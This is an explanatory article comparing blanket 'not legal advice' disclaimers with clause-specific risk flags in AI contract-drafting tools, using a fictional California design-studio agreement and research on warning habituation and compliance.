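# Generic "not legal advice" disclaimers and specific risk flags in AI drafting tools

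## Disclaimers and risk flags on an AI-drafted document

AI drafting tools write contracts, letters and policies from a short request in ordinary language. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are specialist products for lawyers. Providers attach warnings to the output because the tools make mistakes and many users cannot judge a legal document for themselves. A *blanket disclaimer*, such as "This is not legal advice", is a standard statement that limits the tool's claims or the provider's responsibility, with the same wording whatever the draft contains. A *specific risk flag* identifies one clause or claim in the draft and explains what may be wrong with it. The choice between them matters to users, who may not notice a bad clause in time, and to providers, who may be held responsible for it.

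### A contract for a design studio

In a fictional example, the owner of a small design studio in California wants to hire a freelance designer for a $4,000 job. She asks an AI assistant for a contractor agreement and adds two terms of her own. The assistant puts the first in clause 7, a non-compete clause that bars the designer from working for a competing studio for two years after the contract ends. It puts the second in clause 9, which requires the designer to pay the studio a fixed $500 for every day the work is late. Requests like hers are common enough. When California's legislature tightened its rules in 2023, it found that employers in the state were still having staff sign non-competes that were clearly void, meaning without legal effect (bill text on LegiPlex, 2023).

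Suppose the assistant writes the whole agreement and closes with this: "This document is for general information only and is not legal advice. Please consult a qualified lawyer." That is a blanket disclaimer. Now suppose the agreement is the same, word for word, but a note stands beside clause 7:

> Clause 7 bars the designer from working for competing studios for two years after the contract ends. If California law governs this contract, that ban is very likely void, and you could not rely on it. You may want to delete it. If you want to protect client lists or unreleased designs, a narrow confidentiality clause may do that.

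The "very likely" needs some defence because many summaries of California law would omit it. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession", to the extent of the restraint. That wording does not limit the rule to employees. Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California* quotes a federal appeals court making the same point in 2015, and in the decision in Rulings.law's *Tentative Ruling* (2025), a trial judge found four sections of an agreement with independent contractors void under the statute. A further subdivision, in force since January 2024, directs courts to void non-competes in employment however narrowly the employer drew them. Vaquill AI's *California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* (2026), a vendor's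 guide whose writers checked the statute on 6 October 2026, reports no change to the text since January 2024.

A freelancer is not an employee, though, and courts have split over bans outside employment. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges should test restraints in business dealings for reasonableness. Bans that take effect when a job ends remained automatically void, as a later federal appeals ruling on FindLaw explains. On 19 August 2026, a California Court of Appeal held that a two-year ban on a couple who had left a closet-building franchise was void. According to Lathrop GPM's *California Court of Appeal Holds Post-Term Noncompete Unenforceable Under California Law*, the court refused to extend the reasonableness test to bans that stop a person from trading after a business relationship ends. A federal judge in Illinois had gone the other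 way in October 2025 and enforced an 18-month ban against a California franchisee. The Legal 500's *Enforcing Post-termination Noncompetes Against California Franchisees* (2026), written from the franchisor's perspective, places that ruling in a growing line of similar ones. The studio's designer looks much more like the couple in the August case, as an individual under a ban that starts when the work stops, but calling the ban "void" would still overclaim.

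The condition about governing law matters just as much. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that most states enforce non-competes of reasonable length and area, so the same flag on the same clause could be wrong for a studio in another state.

### The four parts of a flag

The note beside clause 7 gives the location of the problem, the problem itself (the ban is very likely void under California law), the consequence (the owner could not rely on the ban) and a next step (deleting the ban, and perhaps protecting confidential material instead).

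Drafters of warnings most easily leave out the consequence, perhaps because it seems to follow from the problem. It may not be clear to a non-lawyer, who could take "void" to mean that the clause does nothing, that the whole contract fails, or that the owner has broken the law by including it. If the designer is a true contractor, the main danger is that the owner shares her client list because she relies on a promise that no California court is likely to enforce. The risk is greater if the law treats the designer as an employee. Section 16600.5, in the text on Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5*, forbids employers to enter into void non-competes or try to enforce them. In June 2026 a North Carolina court held the biotechnology company BioSkryb liable under that section for suing a former executive over promises not to poach its staff and customers. Mondaq's *Liability Knows No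 Borders* reports that both sides had conceded that the promises were void if California law applied, and that the court left the amount of damages for later.

An owner who replaces clause 7 with a sweeping confidentiality clause may still have the same problem. Vaquill AI describes a 2020 case, *Brown v. TGS Management*, in which a California court struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they worked as a non-compete. This is why the word "narrow" is in the sample note.

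Many real warnings have some of these parts and lack others.

| Warning | Place | Problem | Consequence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is not legal advice. Please consult a lawyer." | No | No | No | Yes, for the whole document |
| "Have a lawyer check clause 7." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Clause 7 in yellow | Yes | No | No | No |
| "California voids most non-competes." | By implication | Yes | No | No |
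| The sample note on clause 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Have a lawyer check clause 7" helps by narrowing the search, but the owner cannot weigh a lawyer's fee against a risk that nobody has described, and the lawyer has to find the problem again. Colour alone is even less informative, because yellow might mark an unusual term, a blank for the owner to fill in or a change since the last version. Neither is a full risk flag under the definition above, which requires a description of what may be wrong.

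Clause 9 is harder because the assistant cannot complete the flag without information from the owner. California's 1872 code made clauses that fix the damages for a breach in advance void unless they met a statutory test, as the retired judge Khan (2023) recounts. A 1977 amendment reversed that default for non-consumer contracts such as the studio's. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1671*, the clause now stands unless the person attacking it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. The test in *Graylee v. Castro (2020)* is whether the sum bears a reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have foreseen. At $500 a day, the designer would owe more than the entire $4,000 fee by the ninth day. That looks harsh, but it might be a fair estimate if the studio's own client charges the studio for delay. Only the owner knows what a day's delay would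 cost her, so a useful flag on clause 9 would include that question. A flag that just said "clause 9 is an illegal penalty" could well be a *false alarm*, a flag on a clause that is sound.

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts on how chatbots should answer lay people's legal questions. Participants suggested that a chatbot could ask for missing facts, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Most accepted that it could give legal information but had reservations about legal opinion. Cheong and colleagues explain the difference using a formula that law students learn: issue, rule, analysis, conclusion. Naming the issue and the rule is roughly information, while applying the rule to somebody's facts and drawing the conclusion moves towards opinion. By that distinction, "California voids most non-competes" is information,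 and "your clause 7 is very likely void, so delete it" is opinion or close to it. The parts of a flag that are most useful to the studio owner are therefore the ones closest to unauthorized practice of law (giving legal services without a licence, which US states prohibit). Cheong and colleagues concede that the line between information and opinion is often unclear in practice.

### Where a disclaimer appears

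Providers can put a blanket disclaimer in the terms of use, in a fixed line of the interface or in the reply itself. The terms of use have room for the fullest version, but users typically accept them when they open an account, perhaps months before they want a contract. Some of the experts in the workshops objected to such clauses, which users cannot negotiate and which leave them to bear any damage. A fixed line, such as one under the text box, stays on the screen in every conversation, even when the user's request has nothing to do with law. A sentence in the reply is closest to the draft, but a user who copies the agreement into a word processor may well leave the disclaimer out.

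Texas Bar Practice's *Sample Chatbot Disclaimer*, a template for chatbots on law-firm websites, combines a welcome message with terms-of-use language. Under its five numbered points, the chatbot gives no legal advice and creates no attorney-client relationship; visitors should not send confidential information; the chatbot handles general topics such as scheduling and cannot assess anyone's legal matter; people who need advice should contact the office; and visitors should verify all responses if the chatbot runs on AI. The terms-of-use language follows these points: "By continuing, you acknowledge and accept this disclaimer."

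The law firm sets the disclaimer's whole text before a visitor types anything, so no part of it can depend on the visitor's question. This is adequate for a chatbot that gives directions to the office. A drafting assistant could hardly copy the third point, because it has just written a contract for the user's own situation.

That third point resembles a *scope statement*, which says what the tool checked, what it did not check and what it assumed. But a scope statement concerns the specific job. For the studio it might read: "This draft assumes California law and assumes that the designer is a genuine contractor; neither has been confirmed." Vaquill AI's guide contains both forms. Near the top, it says that it is not legal advice. Later, when it mentions a pending lawsuit over non-compete notices, it says that its account relies on a law firm's alert and not on a reading of the complaint,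 so a reader who cares about the lawsuit knows to check the complaint.

### A flag or a silent change

An assistant that detects the problem with clause 7 could also fix it without telling the owner, by leaving out the non-compete or replacing it with a confidentiality clause. But the owner asked for a two-year ban, and unless she reads the contract closely, she will believe she has one. She may also have facts the assistant lacks. For instance, Section 16600 has exceptions for people who sell a business, so if the "contractor" were selling the owner a rival studio as part of the deal, a non-compete might be lawful and worth having.

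A flag beside the draft leaves that decision to the owner. So does making the change and telling her about it: "Clause 7 is gone because California law very likely voids it; here is the original wording if you want it back." This is in effect a flag, except that the assistant has already made the change. The note's position also matters because a warning inside the contract can be sent to the designer with it, and the owner may not want to tell her counterparty that her own terms are weak.

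### What each warning is for

Much of the disagreement about disclaimers comes from treating them as if they had a single purpose. A provider may want to protect itself if a draft goes wrong, give users realistic expectations of the tool, or inform a decision about one clause. A term that shifts losses to the user can protect the provider even if the user never read it, provided a court enforces it. A general warning about the limits of AI works if users' overall trust ends up close to the tool's actual reliability. A note on a specific clause works if it helps the user make a better decision about that clause, whether or not a court would enforce the terms of use.

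One text can serve more than one of these ends. Texas Bar Practice says its template should set expectations, protect confidentiality and keep the firm within legal ethics rules. In workshops run by Cheong and colleagues, legal experts could choose among seven types of chatbot reply, ranging from a bare content warning or a refusal to a recommendation of what to do, or write their own. Nobody voted for the content warning, yet the same experts wanted chatbots to include caveats about their limited abilities, the lack of legal privilege and the incomplete facts. They seem to have accepted disclaimers alongside an answer but not in place of one. This evidence is modest because each participant chose only two to four cases, mostly questions about matters such as housing, employment and family law, and nobody reviewed an AI-drafted contract.

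### How much information each warning carries

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between the two warnings exact. Start with the odds that a clause is defective. After a message arrives, multiply those odds by the number of times likelier the message is when the clause is defective than when it is sound. With *D* for a defective clause, *S* for a sound one and *m* for the message:

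P(D | m) / P(S | m) = [P(m | D) / P(m | S)] × [P(D) / P(S)]

If a provider attaches "this is not legal advice" to every draft, the disclaimer is certain to appear whether or not the draft has a problem. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing it doesn't change the odds of a problem.

A risk flag can greatly change the estimated chance that a clause is defective. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of clauses are defective, and that a tool flags 80% of defective clauses and 10% of sound ones. A defective clause is then eight times as likely to be flagged as a sound one. A flag therefore raises the odds of a defect from 1:9 to 8:9, which is an increase in probability from 10% to about 47%. If a clause is not flagged, the probability falls to about 2.4%. These results depend on the tool's accuracy, and a tool that flagged sound and defective clauses at the same rate would help the owner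 no more than the disclaimer does.

Whether a disclaimer is blanket depends more on when it is used than on its wording. If an assistant added "please consult a lawyer" only to drafts in which it had detected a problem, a user who knew this could infer that the draft had a detected problem, but not which clause to look at. A user who has seen the same words under a hundred harmless letters has no reason to read them differently under the next one.

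On the legal website Justia, the page for section 16600 in the *2016 California Code* (2016) opens with a notice that a newer version of the code exists. Below the statute is a disclaimer that "These codes may not be the most recent version", which would fit a page from any year. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) opens without the notice, so the notice gives readers a reason to distrust the 2016 page in particular. They would be right to distrust it, because the 2016 text lacks the subdivision on employment that took effect in 2024.

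A disclaimer can still change what the studio owner believes about the tool as a whole. If she had assumed the assistant was as good as a lawyer, the disclaimer might raise her estimate of the chance that any given clause is defective from one in ten to one in five. But that doubt applies equally to the non-compete and to the clause with the studio's postal address, so if she has time to check only one of them, the disclaimer gives her no reason to choose the non-compete.

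## Whether users notice a warning they have seen many times

A note beside clause 7 can change the studio owner's mind only if she reads it. Researchers who study warnings divide the path from a warning to a decision into stages to find where a particular warning fails. One example is psychologist Michael Wogalter's communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model, which computer-security researchers later used to study web browser warnings.

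### From the screen to a decision

In Wogalter's (2002) diagram, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. For the studio's contract, the source is the assistant or the company behind it, the channel is text on a screen, and the receiver is the owner. She has to pay attention to the warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated enough to act. According to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, the process can stop at any of these stages.

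Attention means noticing the warning and then reading it long enough to take it in. The owner may never notice "This is not legal advice" at the end of a reply if she goes straight to the contract. She is more likely to notice a note beside clause 7 because it is next to text she has a reason to read, but the note is several sentences long and she may stop after the first.

At the comprehension stage, the practical meaning of the disclaimer is harder to understand than its wording. The owner asked for a contract and received one, so she may take "not legal advice" for a formality. The note on clause 7 is clearer about the problem, but it applies only "if California law governs this contract", and she may not know how to tell whether it does.

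Whether users believe a warning depends partly on their experience. An owner who has used ten AI drafts without trouble may decide that the disclaimer exists to protect the provider. She may also doubt the flag if she once signed a similar ban herself and nobody told her it was void.

Motivation depends on what the owner has to give up. Following the disclaimer means paying a lawyer for a $4,000 job. Following the flag only means deleting the ban, but she wanted that clause. Even if she is convinced, she may fail at the last stage, behaviour. She may intend to call a lawyer and never do it, or delete the ban from this contract but leave it in the template for the next one.

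The model works as a checklist. It cannot predict how many people drop out at each stage, so researchers have to count them.

### How rarely people open standard terms

Users can notice a disclaimer in the terms of use only if they open the page. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. They were testing a claim from the economics of contracts that a minority of careful readers is enough to keep sellers from using unfavourable terms on everyone.

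Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Opening the page took almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the work of reading and understanding the terms deterred shoppers.

If users of a drafting tool behaved the same way, a disclaimer in the terms of use would reach at most one or two in a thousand. People about to rely on a contract may be more careful than people buying software, but probably not by enough to make the terms of use a good way to inform them. The study is much less relevant to a one-line disclaimer in the reply itself, which users see without opening anything.

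### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that do not

Browser warnings are the closest well-studied equivalent of an on-screen disclaimer. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, collected data from 60 people who believed they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item through eBay. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a phishing email, which imitates a trusted company to steal personal details, with a link to a fake login page. All but two participants followed at least one link, and most of them were then shown a browser warning.

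Firefox and Internet Explorer each had an active warning, which replaced or blocked the page until the user chose whether to leave or continue. Internet Explorer also had a passive warning, a small box that appeared over the page without offering a choice. A control group used older browsers that gave no warning.

By the researchers' count, 79% of the people who saw an active warning heeded it, compared with 13% (one of eight) of those who noticed the passive warning. Nine of the ten people in the passive group gave their details to a fake site, the same number as in the control group.

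Part of that gap probably comes from other faults in the passive box. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten people missed it at least once for this reason. The researchers grouped participants by the browser they already used rather than at random, and the passive and control groups had only ten people each.

The two active warnings both forced users to make a choice, but their results also differed widely. All 20 Firefox users avoided the fake sites, while nine of the 20 people shown Internet Explorer's active warning gave their details to them. Half of the Internet Explorer group thought they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar-looking page for websites with expired security certificates, which are usually a much smaller problem. People who recognised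 a warning were less likely to read all of it (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. These are correlations among 47 people, and the warnings differed in other ways too, but the participants' comments support the idea that they had learned to dismiss a serious warning by repeatedly seeing a similar, harmless one.

The interviews also give evidence about the later stages of Wogalter's model. All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they did not trust it. One of the three trusted the warning but thought "it couldn't be that bad" because the browser still let him continue. Of the 26 people who read a warning to the end, 22 did so because it seemed to be about a bad consequence. This is a reason to put the consequence near the start of a flag, where the owner will see it while deciding whether to keep reading.

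Other participants ignored the warning because the fake website looked trustworthy. Drafting tools have a similar problem. An AI-written contract with numbered clauses and confident legal wording looks finished, which can make a small warning easy to ignore.

### What users do outside the laboratory

Laboratory studies can make people look more careless than they are. In one test of certificate warnings, 46% of participants said they clicked through to the page behind the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013) describe that result in *Alice in Warningland* and avoid the problem by using data that Firefox and Chrome collected from people who had agreed to share it. They counted how many of 25.4 million warnings users clicked through during ordinary browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013.

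Users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For phishing warnings, the rates were 9.1% and 18.0%. Users turned back in most of these cases, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people ignore warnings. But they clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings in Chrome, compared with 33.0% in Firefox.

Some of that difference comes from the way the two browsers count repeat visits. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a faulty site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of somebody who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person's click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The Chrome user also sees the same warning nine times for a site she has decided to trust, which may well make her less attentive to the next warning. A drafting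 tool would create the same problem if it flagged a clause in every new version of a contract after the owner had decided to keep it.

Chrome's certificate warnings also give some evidence about frequency, because the browser explained the particular error in its main text.

| Error in the website's certificate | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Click-through rate | Time in which users had clicked through about half |
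|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer the browser does not trust | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong website name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Users clicked through the most common certificate error more often and faster than any other. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, in which people who get too many warnings pay less attention to warnings in general. The behaviour could also be partly sensible, because a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit and its regular users learn to expect it, whereas an expired certificate on a site that used to work is unexpected.

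Firefox's main warning did not show the type of error, and the type made little difference to what users did. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Firefox figures cover only people who had already started to click through, and they were likely to continue whatever the error was.

The results are clearer on extra information, which users rarely open. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. A flag that showed the owner only "Possible issue in clause 7" and put the explanation behind a link would therefore lose most of its value. Requiring extra clicks also did little to protect people. Chrome users dismissed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though dismissing one took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

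### How fast attention falls

Habituation is a decline in attention to a warning as a person sees it repeatedly. Most early studies inferred it from behaviour, which could have other explanations, such as a reasoned decision that the warning does not matter. Researchers at Brigham Young University and elsewhere tried to observe it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

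Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply as people saw the same images again. It fell for both pictures of ordinary software and security warnings, but more steeply for the warnings. They concluded that habituation follows from the way the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, then measured how quickly habituation sets in. The abstract, reproduced on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (*How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, 2015), reports a dramatic drop after only the second exposure and further falls after that. "Polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown, held attention substantially better in both the brain scanner and a separate test that tracked mouse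 movements.

Those experiments did not show whether attention recovers after a break, which matters for people who draft contracts only occasionally. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported on 15 people who lay in a scanner at the same time every day for five days. Each day they saw 260 images, 160 of them warnings, while an eye tracker counted their fixations, the points where their eyes came to rest. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest switched among four versions, one with a symbol, one with a red background and two with different animations.

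Average fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a single day, they fell by about 0.25 each time a warning was repeated, so the fourth viewing drew about 0.75 fewer than the first. After a night without warnings, they rose by about 0.37. By a rough calculation from these figures, that is only half of the day's decline, which would explain why attention kept falling over the week. The scans showed clear recovery on the second, third and fourth days and no significant recovery on the fifth.

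Varying the warning's appearance slowed the decline in fixations from about 0.31 per repetition to about 0.20, but did not improve recovery overnight. The sample was very small, and participants saw 160 warnings in about 15 minutes, far more than people see outside a laboratory.

### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

In a second experiment, which was closer to real life, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that an outside company ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, each student chose three apps from a list of ten, installed them on an Android phone and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on the researchers' instructions, which were to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit cards.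 About a third of the warnings contained a risky permission.

The final data covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%. Here too, students were more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more.

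The permissions on the list changed from app to app in both groups, so the students with the unchanging design were ignoring warnings that were specific to each app and named a harm they had agreed to avoid. In this respect, the warnings were much more like risk flags than blanket disclaimers. The specific wording did not prevent a decline, but whether it slowed the decline is unknown because there was no third group that saw identical text every time.

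One reason may be that people stop checking whether the text inside a familiar box has changed. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately.

### From browsers to drafting tools

A disclaimer under a chat window is even less intrusive than Internet Explorer's passive warning box, because it does not appear at a particular moment and never covers anything. The browser results therefore give little reason to think that people keep noticing it. But most flags in the margin of a document are passive too. The 79% who heeded an active phishing warning had to make a choice before they could continue. A provider cannot assume a similar result from a coloured note beside clause 7, which users can ignore and keep working.

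Users have a reason to dismiss a browser warning because it blocks the page they want. A flag on a clause helps the studio owner improve the contract she is already working on. This should make her more willing to read it, although the browser studies cannot confirm that.

Flags also have an advantage over the disclaimer because people see them less often, at least if they use the tool for contracts only occasionally. Suppose the owner uses the same chatbot ten times every working day and asks it for four contracts a year, with three flags in each. She will see the disclaimer under the chat about 2,500 times a year and a flag 12 times. The students in the phone experiment saw about 70 warnings each in three weeks, and she would need almost six years to see that many flags. Her attention would also have months to recover between contracts, though no experiment here measured recovery over more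 than a few days. An employee who reviews ten contracts a week with five flags in each would pass 70 flags in the second week.

These sums assume that a flag is unlike everything else on the owner's screen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports, from two field experiments and one fMRI experiment, that habituation to frequent, harmless notifications can carry over to security warnings that look like them, even when people have never seen the warnings before or can consciously tell the two apart. If a contract flag looks like a spelling correction or a routine comment in a word processor, the owner may already be used to ignoring it the first time she sees one. The carry-over was weaker when the warning looked different or required a different kind of response.

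### Flags that look alike

A flag is likely to keep its advantage over a disclaimer only if it appears rarely and its appearance varies. Language models can easily produce flags that are too similar. If every flag has the same amber icon, appears in the same place and opens with "You may want to review this clause", users can recognise it as a flag at a glance and skip the part that differs. They would learn to skip it sooner if some flags were wrong.

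Changing a warning's appearance at random, as the experimenters did, would slow the rate at which users stop noticing it. But colour can carry meaning in a contract. If red marks a clause that is probably void and yellow marks an unusual one, a tool that shuffles the colours to hold attention makes it impossible to tell the two apart by colour. It is probably better to vary appearance by making serious flags look different from minor ones. Egelman and colleagues similarly recommended that browser designers make phishing warnings look different from less serious ones and use them only when there is a clear danger.

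The tool can also vary how the owner responds. For clause 9, she has to enter a figure for what a day's delay would cost the studio, which she cannot do by reflex as she could click "OK". For clause 7, the tool might ask her to keep, narrow or delete the ban before she downloads the contract. Such questions would soon become routine if the tool asked one about every clause, so a provider would have to save them for problems that justify an interruption.

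A provider could use the same techniques on a blanket disclaimer, for example by changing its colour or moving it around the screen. People would probably notice it more often, but it might draw some of their attention away from flags that name specific clauses.

*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes keeping warnings about standard contract terms rare. Sellers could enforce a term that is both unexpected and unfavourable only if they disclosed it in a warning box with a standard border. They would have to leave out any term that met or exceeded consumers' expectations and list the rest in order of importance to consumers. Because the border would look the same on every contract, the box would depend on rarity alone to keep people's attention.

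## Whether users act more often on a specific warning

The studio owner could read and understand the note beside clause 7 and still send the contract unchanged. Researchers who study whether people act on warnings often compare "general" warnings with "specific" ones, but they use "specific" to mean several things. A warning can name the hazard ("California law very likely voids this ban"), state the consequence ("you could not rely on it"), give an instruction ("delete the clause") or appear when the reader has to decide. The note beside clause 7 does all four, so if owners act on it more often than on "this is not legal advice", any of these features could be the reason. A provider with room for only one short sentence needs to know which matters most.

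### Instructions on a drain cleaner

The clearest attempt to separate these features was an experiment with household chemicals. J. Paul Frantz, then a doctoral student in engineering at the University of Michigan, gave 80 undergraduates a drain cleaner and a wood sealant, both hazardous if misused. According to Pobojewski's *Product warning labels*, a report from the university's news service, Frantz told the students that he was testing how background music affects household tasks. A hidden camera recorded them as they unblocked a sink and sealed a plant stand, so he didn't have to rely on their accounts of what they did.

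Frantz wrote four labels for each product. One followed the label shoppers see, with the safety information in its own section. The others varied where that information appeared, how explicit its instructions were, and whether the text was a paragraph or a numbered list.

When Frantz moved the information from the warning section into the directions for use, the share of students who read it rose from 48% to 82%. Pobojewski calls this "more than doubled", but it is an increase of about 70%. More than twice as many students took a precaution when the label used explicit wording, something like "open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated area". Explicit precautions within the directions produced six times the compliance of the original label. The numbered list made no significant difference.

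The effects are large, but the experiment was small. If Frantz divided the students evenly, only about 20 used each version of a label. Pobojewski also gives the compliance results only as ratios. A sixfold increase could mean a rise from 5% to 30%, which would leave most people unprotected, or from 15% to 90%.

Frantz attributed this to people scanning a label for the part that helps them finish their task and ignoring the rest. The studio owner's task is to get a contract to the designer. "Please consult a qualified lawyer" has the same weakness as "use in a well-ventilated area", because she has to work out what to do, starting with what to ask the lawyer. "Delete clause 7" is closer to "open a window", because it gives her a specific action to take.

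The result on position also matters for tools that write good flags but collect them in a list after the contract. Each item may name a clause and explain the problem, but the list, like a manufacturer's warning section, is outside the part the reader needs. Of the product-label experiments described here, the experiment on position comes nearest to isolating timing, because students saw the precaution at the step where they had to take it.

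Opening a window is easy, though, and the students had no reason to want it shut. The owner asked for the ban in clause 7, so they will probably be more reluctant to follow an equally clear instruction to delete it.

### Stating the consequence

One way to overcome a user's resistance is to tell her what could go wrong. Laughery, Rowe-Hallbert and colleagues (1991), in *Effects of Explicitness in Conveying Severity Information in Product Warnings*, varied how specifically warnings on common products described the possible injury. They distinguished this from severity, which is how bad the injury is. "May be harmful" and "may cause permanent blindness" could describe the same chemical, but only the second names the injury. People rated the danger as more severe when the warning was explicit, and said they would be more careful.

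The result supports including the consequence in a flag, but it concerns only perceptions and intentions, and saying you will be careful is much easier than being careful. It is also hard to know how much of the effect would carry over from warnings about physical injury to warnings about an unenforceable promise.

Warnings that spell out consequences may reduce sales. In the first experiment of *Effects of Warning Explicitness on Consumer Product Purchase Intentions*, 66 people considered everyday products that differed in price, quality and the explicitness of the warning. They were significantly more likely to choose products with vaguer warnings. A drafting tool that writes "you could lose your client list" beside a clause might similarly look more dangerous than a rival that writes the same clause and adds "consult a lawyer". The purchases were hypothetical, and many users will have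 chosen a drafting tool before they see any of its flags. Even so, a provider that tests only whether customers like its warnings could end up with less informative ones.

### Pooled results from product warnings

Single experiments like these can easily overstate an effect, so meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are a useful check. An influential 2004 meta-analysis by Argo and Main covered 72 results from 39 papers, too few to separate the effects of most label features. *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) reports a larger analysis, conducted with three co-authors, of 243 results from 66 papers published between 1983 and mid-2014.

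Purmehdi expresses each effect as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no relationship. If only one of two equal groups sees a warning, and half of all the participants take the precaution, *r* equals the difference between the groups' compliance rates. The average effect of having a label at all was 0.24, which in this example would mean 62% compliance with the label and 38% without it.

The pooled figure closest to specificity is 0.25, for a label's "content". That category includes explicit instructions, but also signal words such as "danger", the source of the message and whether the label follows a standard American format. Purmehdi does not separate these elements, so the figure cannot be read as the effect of specific wording alone. Purmehdi also does not report whether better content mainly helped people to notice, understand or obey a warning.

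Effects also vary widely around the average. For content, the effect in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.69, so a rewritten warning could do nothing or even make things worse. A more noticeable location had a somewhat larger average effect of 0.32, in line with Frantz's result, but this average is based on nine results from 838 people.

Purmehdi's most useful comparison for drafting tools is between two kinds of label. "Safe-use" labels give instructions for using a product without getting hurt, such as wearing gloves. "Moderation or cessation" labels, such as those on cigarettes, advise using less of a product or none at all.

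| Outcome | Safe-use labels (*r*) | Moderation or cessation labels (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgment | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of label had similar effects on what people noticed, remembered and thought, but safe-use labels had about twice the effect on behaviour. Purmehdi suggests that people comply more readily when they can still get what they wanted from the product. If the sample note on clause 7 offers a narrow confidentiality clause, the owner can follow the note and still protect her designs. To follow a disclaimer against relying on the document, she would have to give up using the document she came for.

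The difference could also come from the products. Cigarettes account for 104 of the 243 results, and smokers may ignore a label because they are addicted, a reason that doesn't apply to using drain cleaner without gloves. The table therefore cannot show how much compliance would rise if someone rewrote a "stop" warning as advice on safe use, although Purmehdi recommends trying it.

Purmehdi uses "behaviour" broadly, to include observed actions such as putting on protective equipment, intentions to buy or to smoke, and even people's opinions about whether a label would encourage others to quit. The softer measures could inflate the results. However, the average effect in field experiments (0.31) was almost the same as in laboratory experiments with a control group (0.32), while surveys produced a much smaller one (0.14). The effect of warnings does not seem to disappear outside the laboratory,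 though its size for real actions is uncertain.

### A general warning against tags on headlines

Social media allows a direct comparison between a blanket disclaimer and a specific flag, which product labels rarely do because each label concerns one product. In 2017, Facebook showed users general tips for spotting false news and attached "Disputed" tags to individual stories that fact-checkers had rejected. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on 2,994 American adults recruited through Amazon's online work platform.

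Each participant read nine political headlines, three true and six false, except for a control group that saw none. Some first saw a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips, while others saw a similar image with harmless instructions. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no tags, "Disputed" tags or "Rated false" tags on four of the six false headlines. Both kinds of tag named the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact. Participants then rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

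| Warning | Average rating of false headlines | Estimated change for false headlines | Estimated change for true headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | | |
| General warning | 1.90 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tag | 1.73 | −0.24 | No measurable change |
| "Rated false" tag | 1.62 | −0.34 | No measurable change |

The estimated changes come from a regression that allows for differences between headlines. For the tags, the second column covers only tagged false headlines, and the last column shows the effect on true headlines, which were never tagged. The general warning reduced belief in false headlines by 0.08 standard deviations, the "Disputed" tag by 0.26 and the "Rated false" tag by 0.38.

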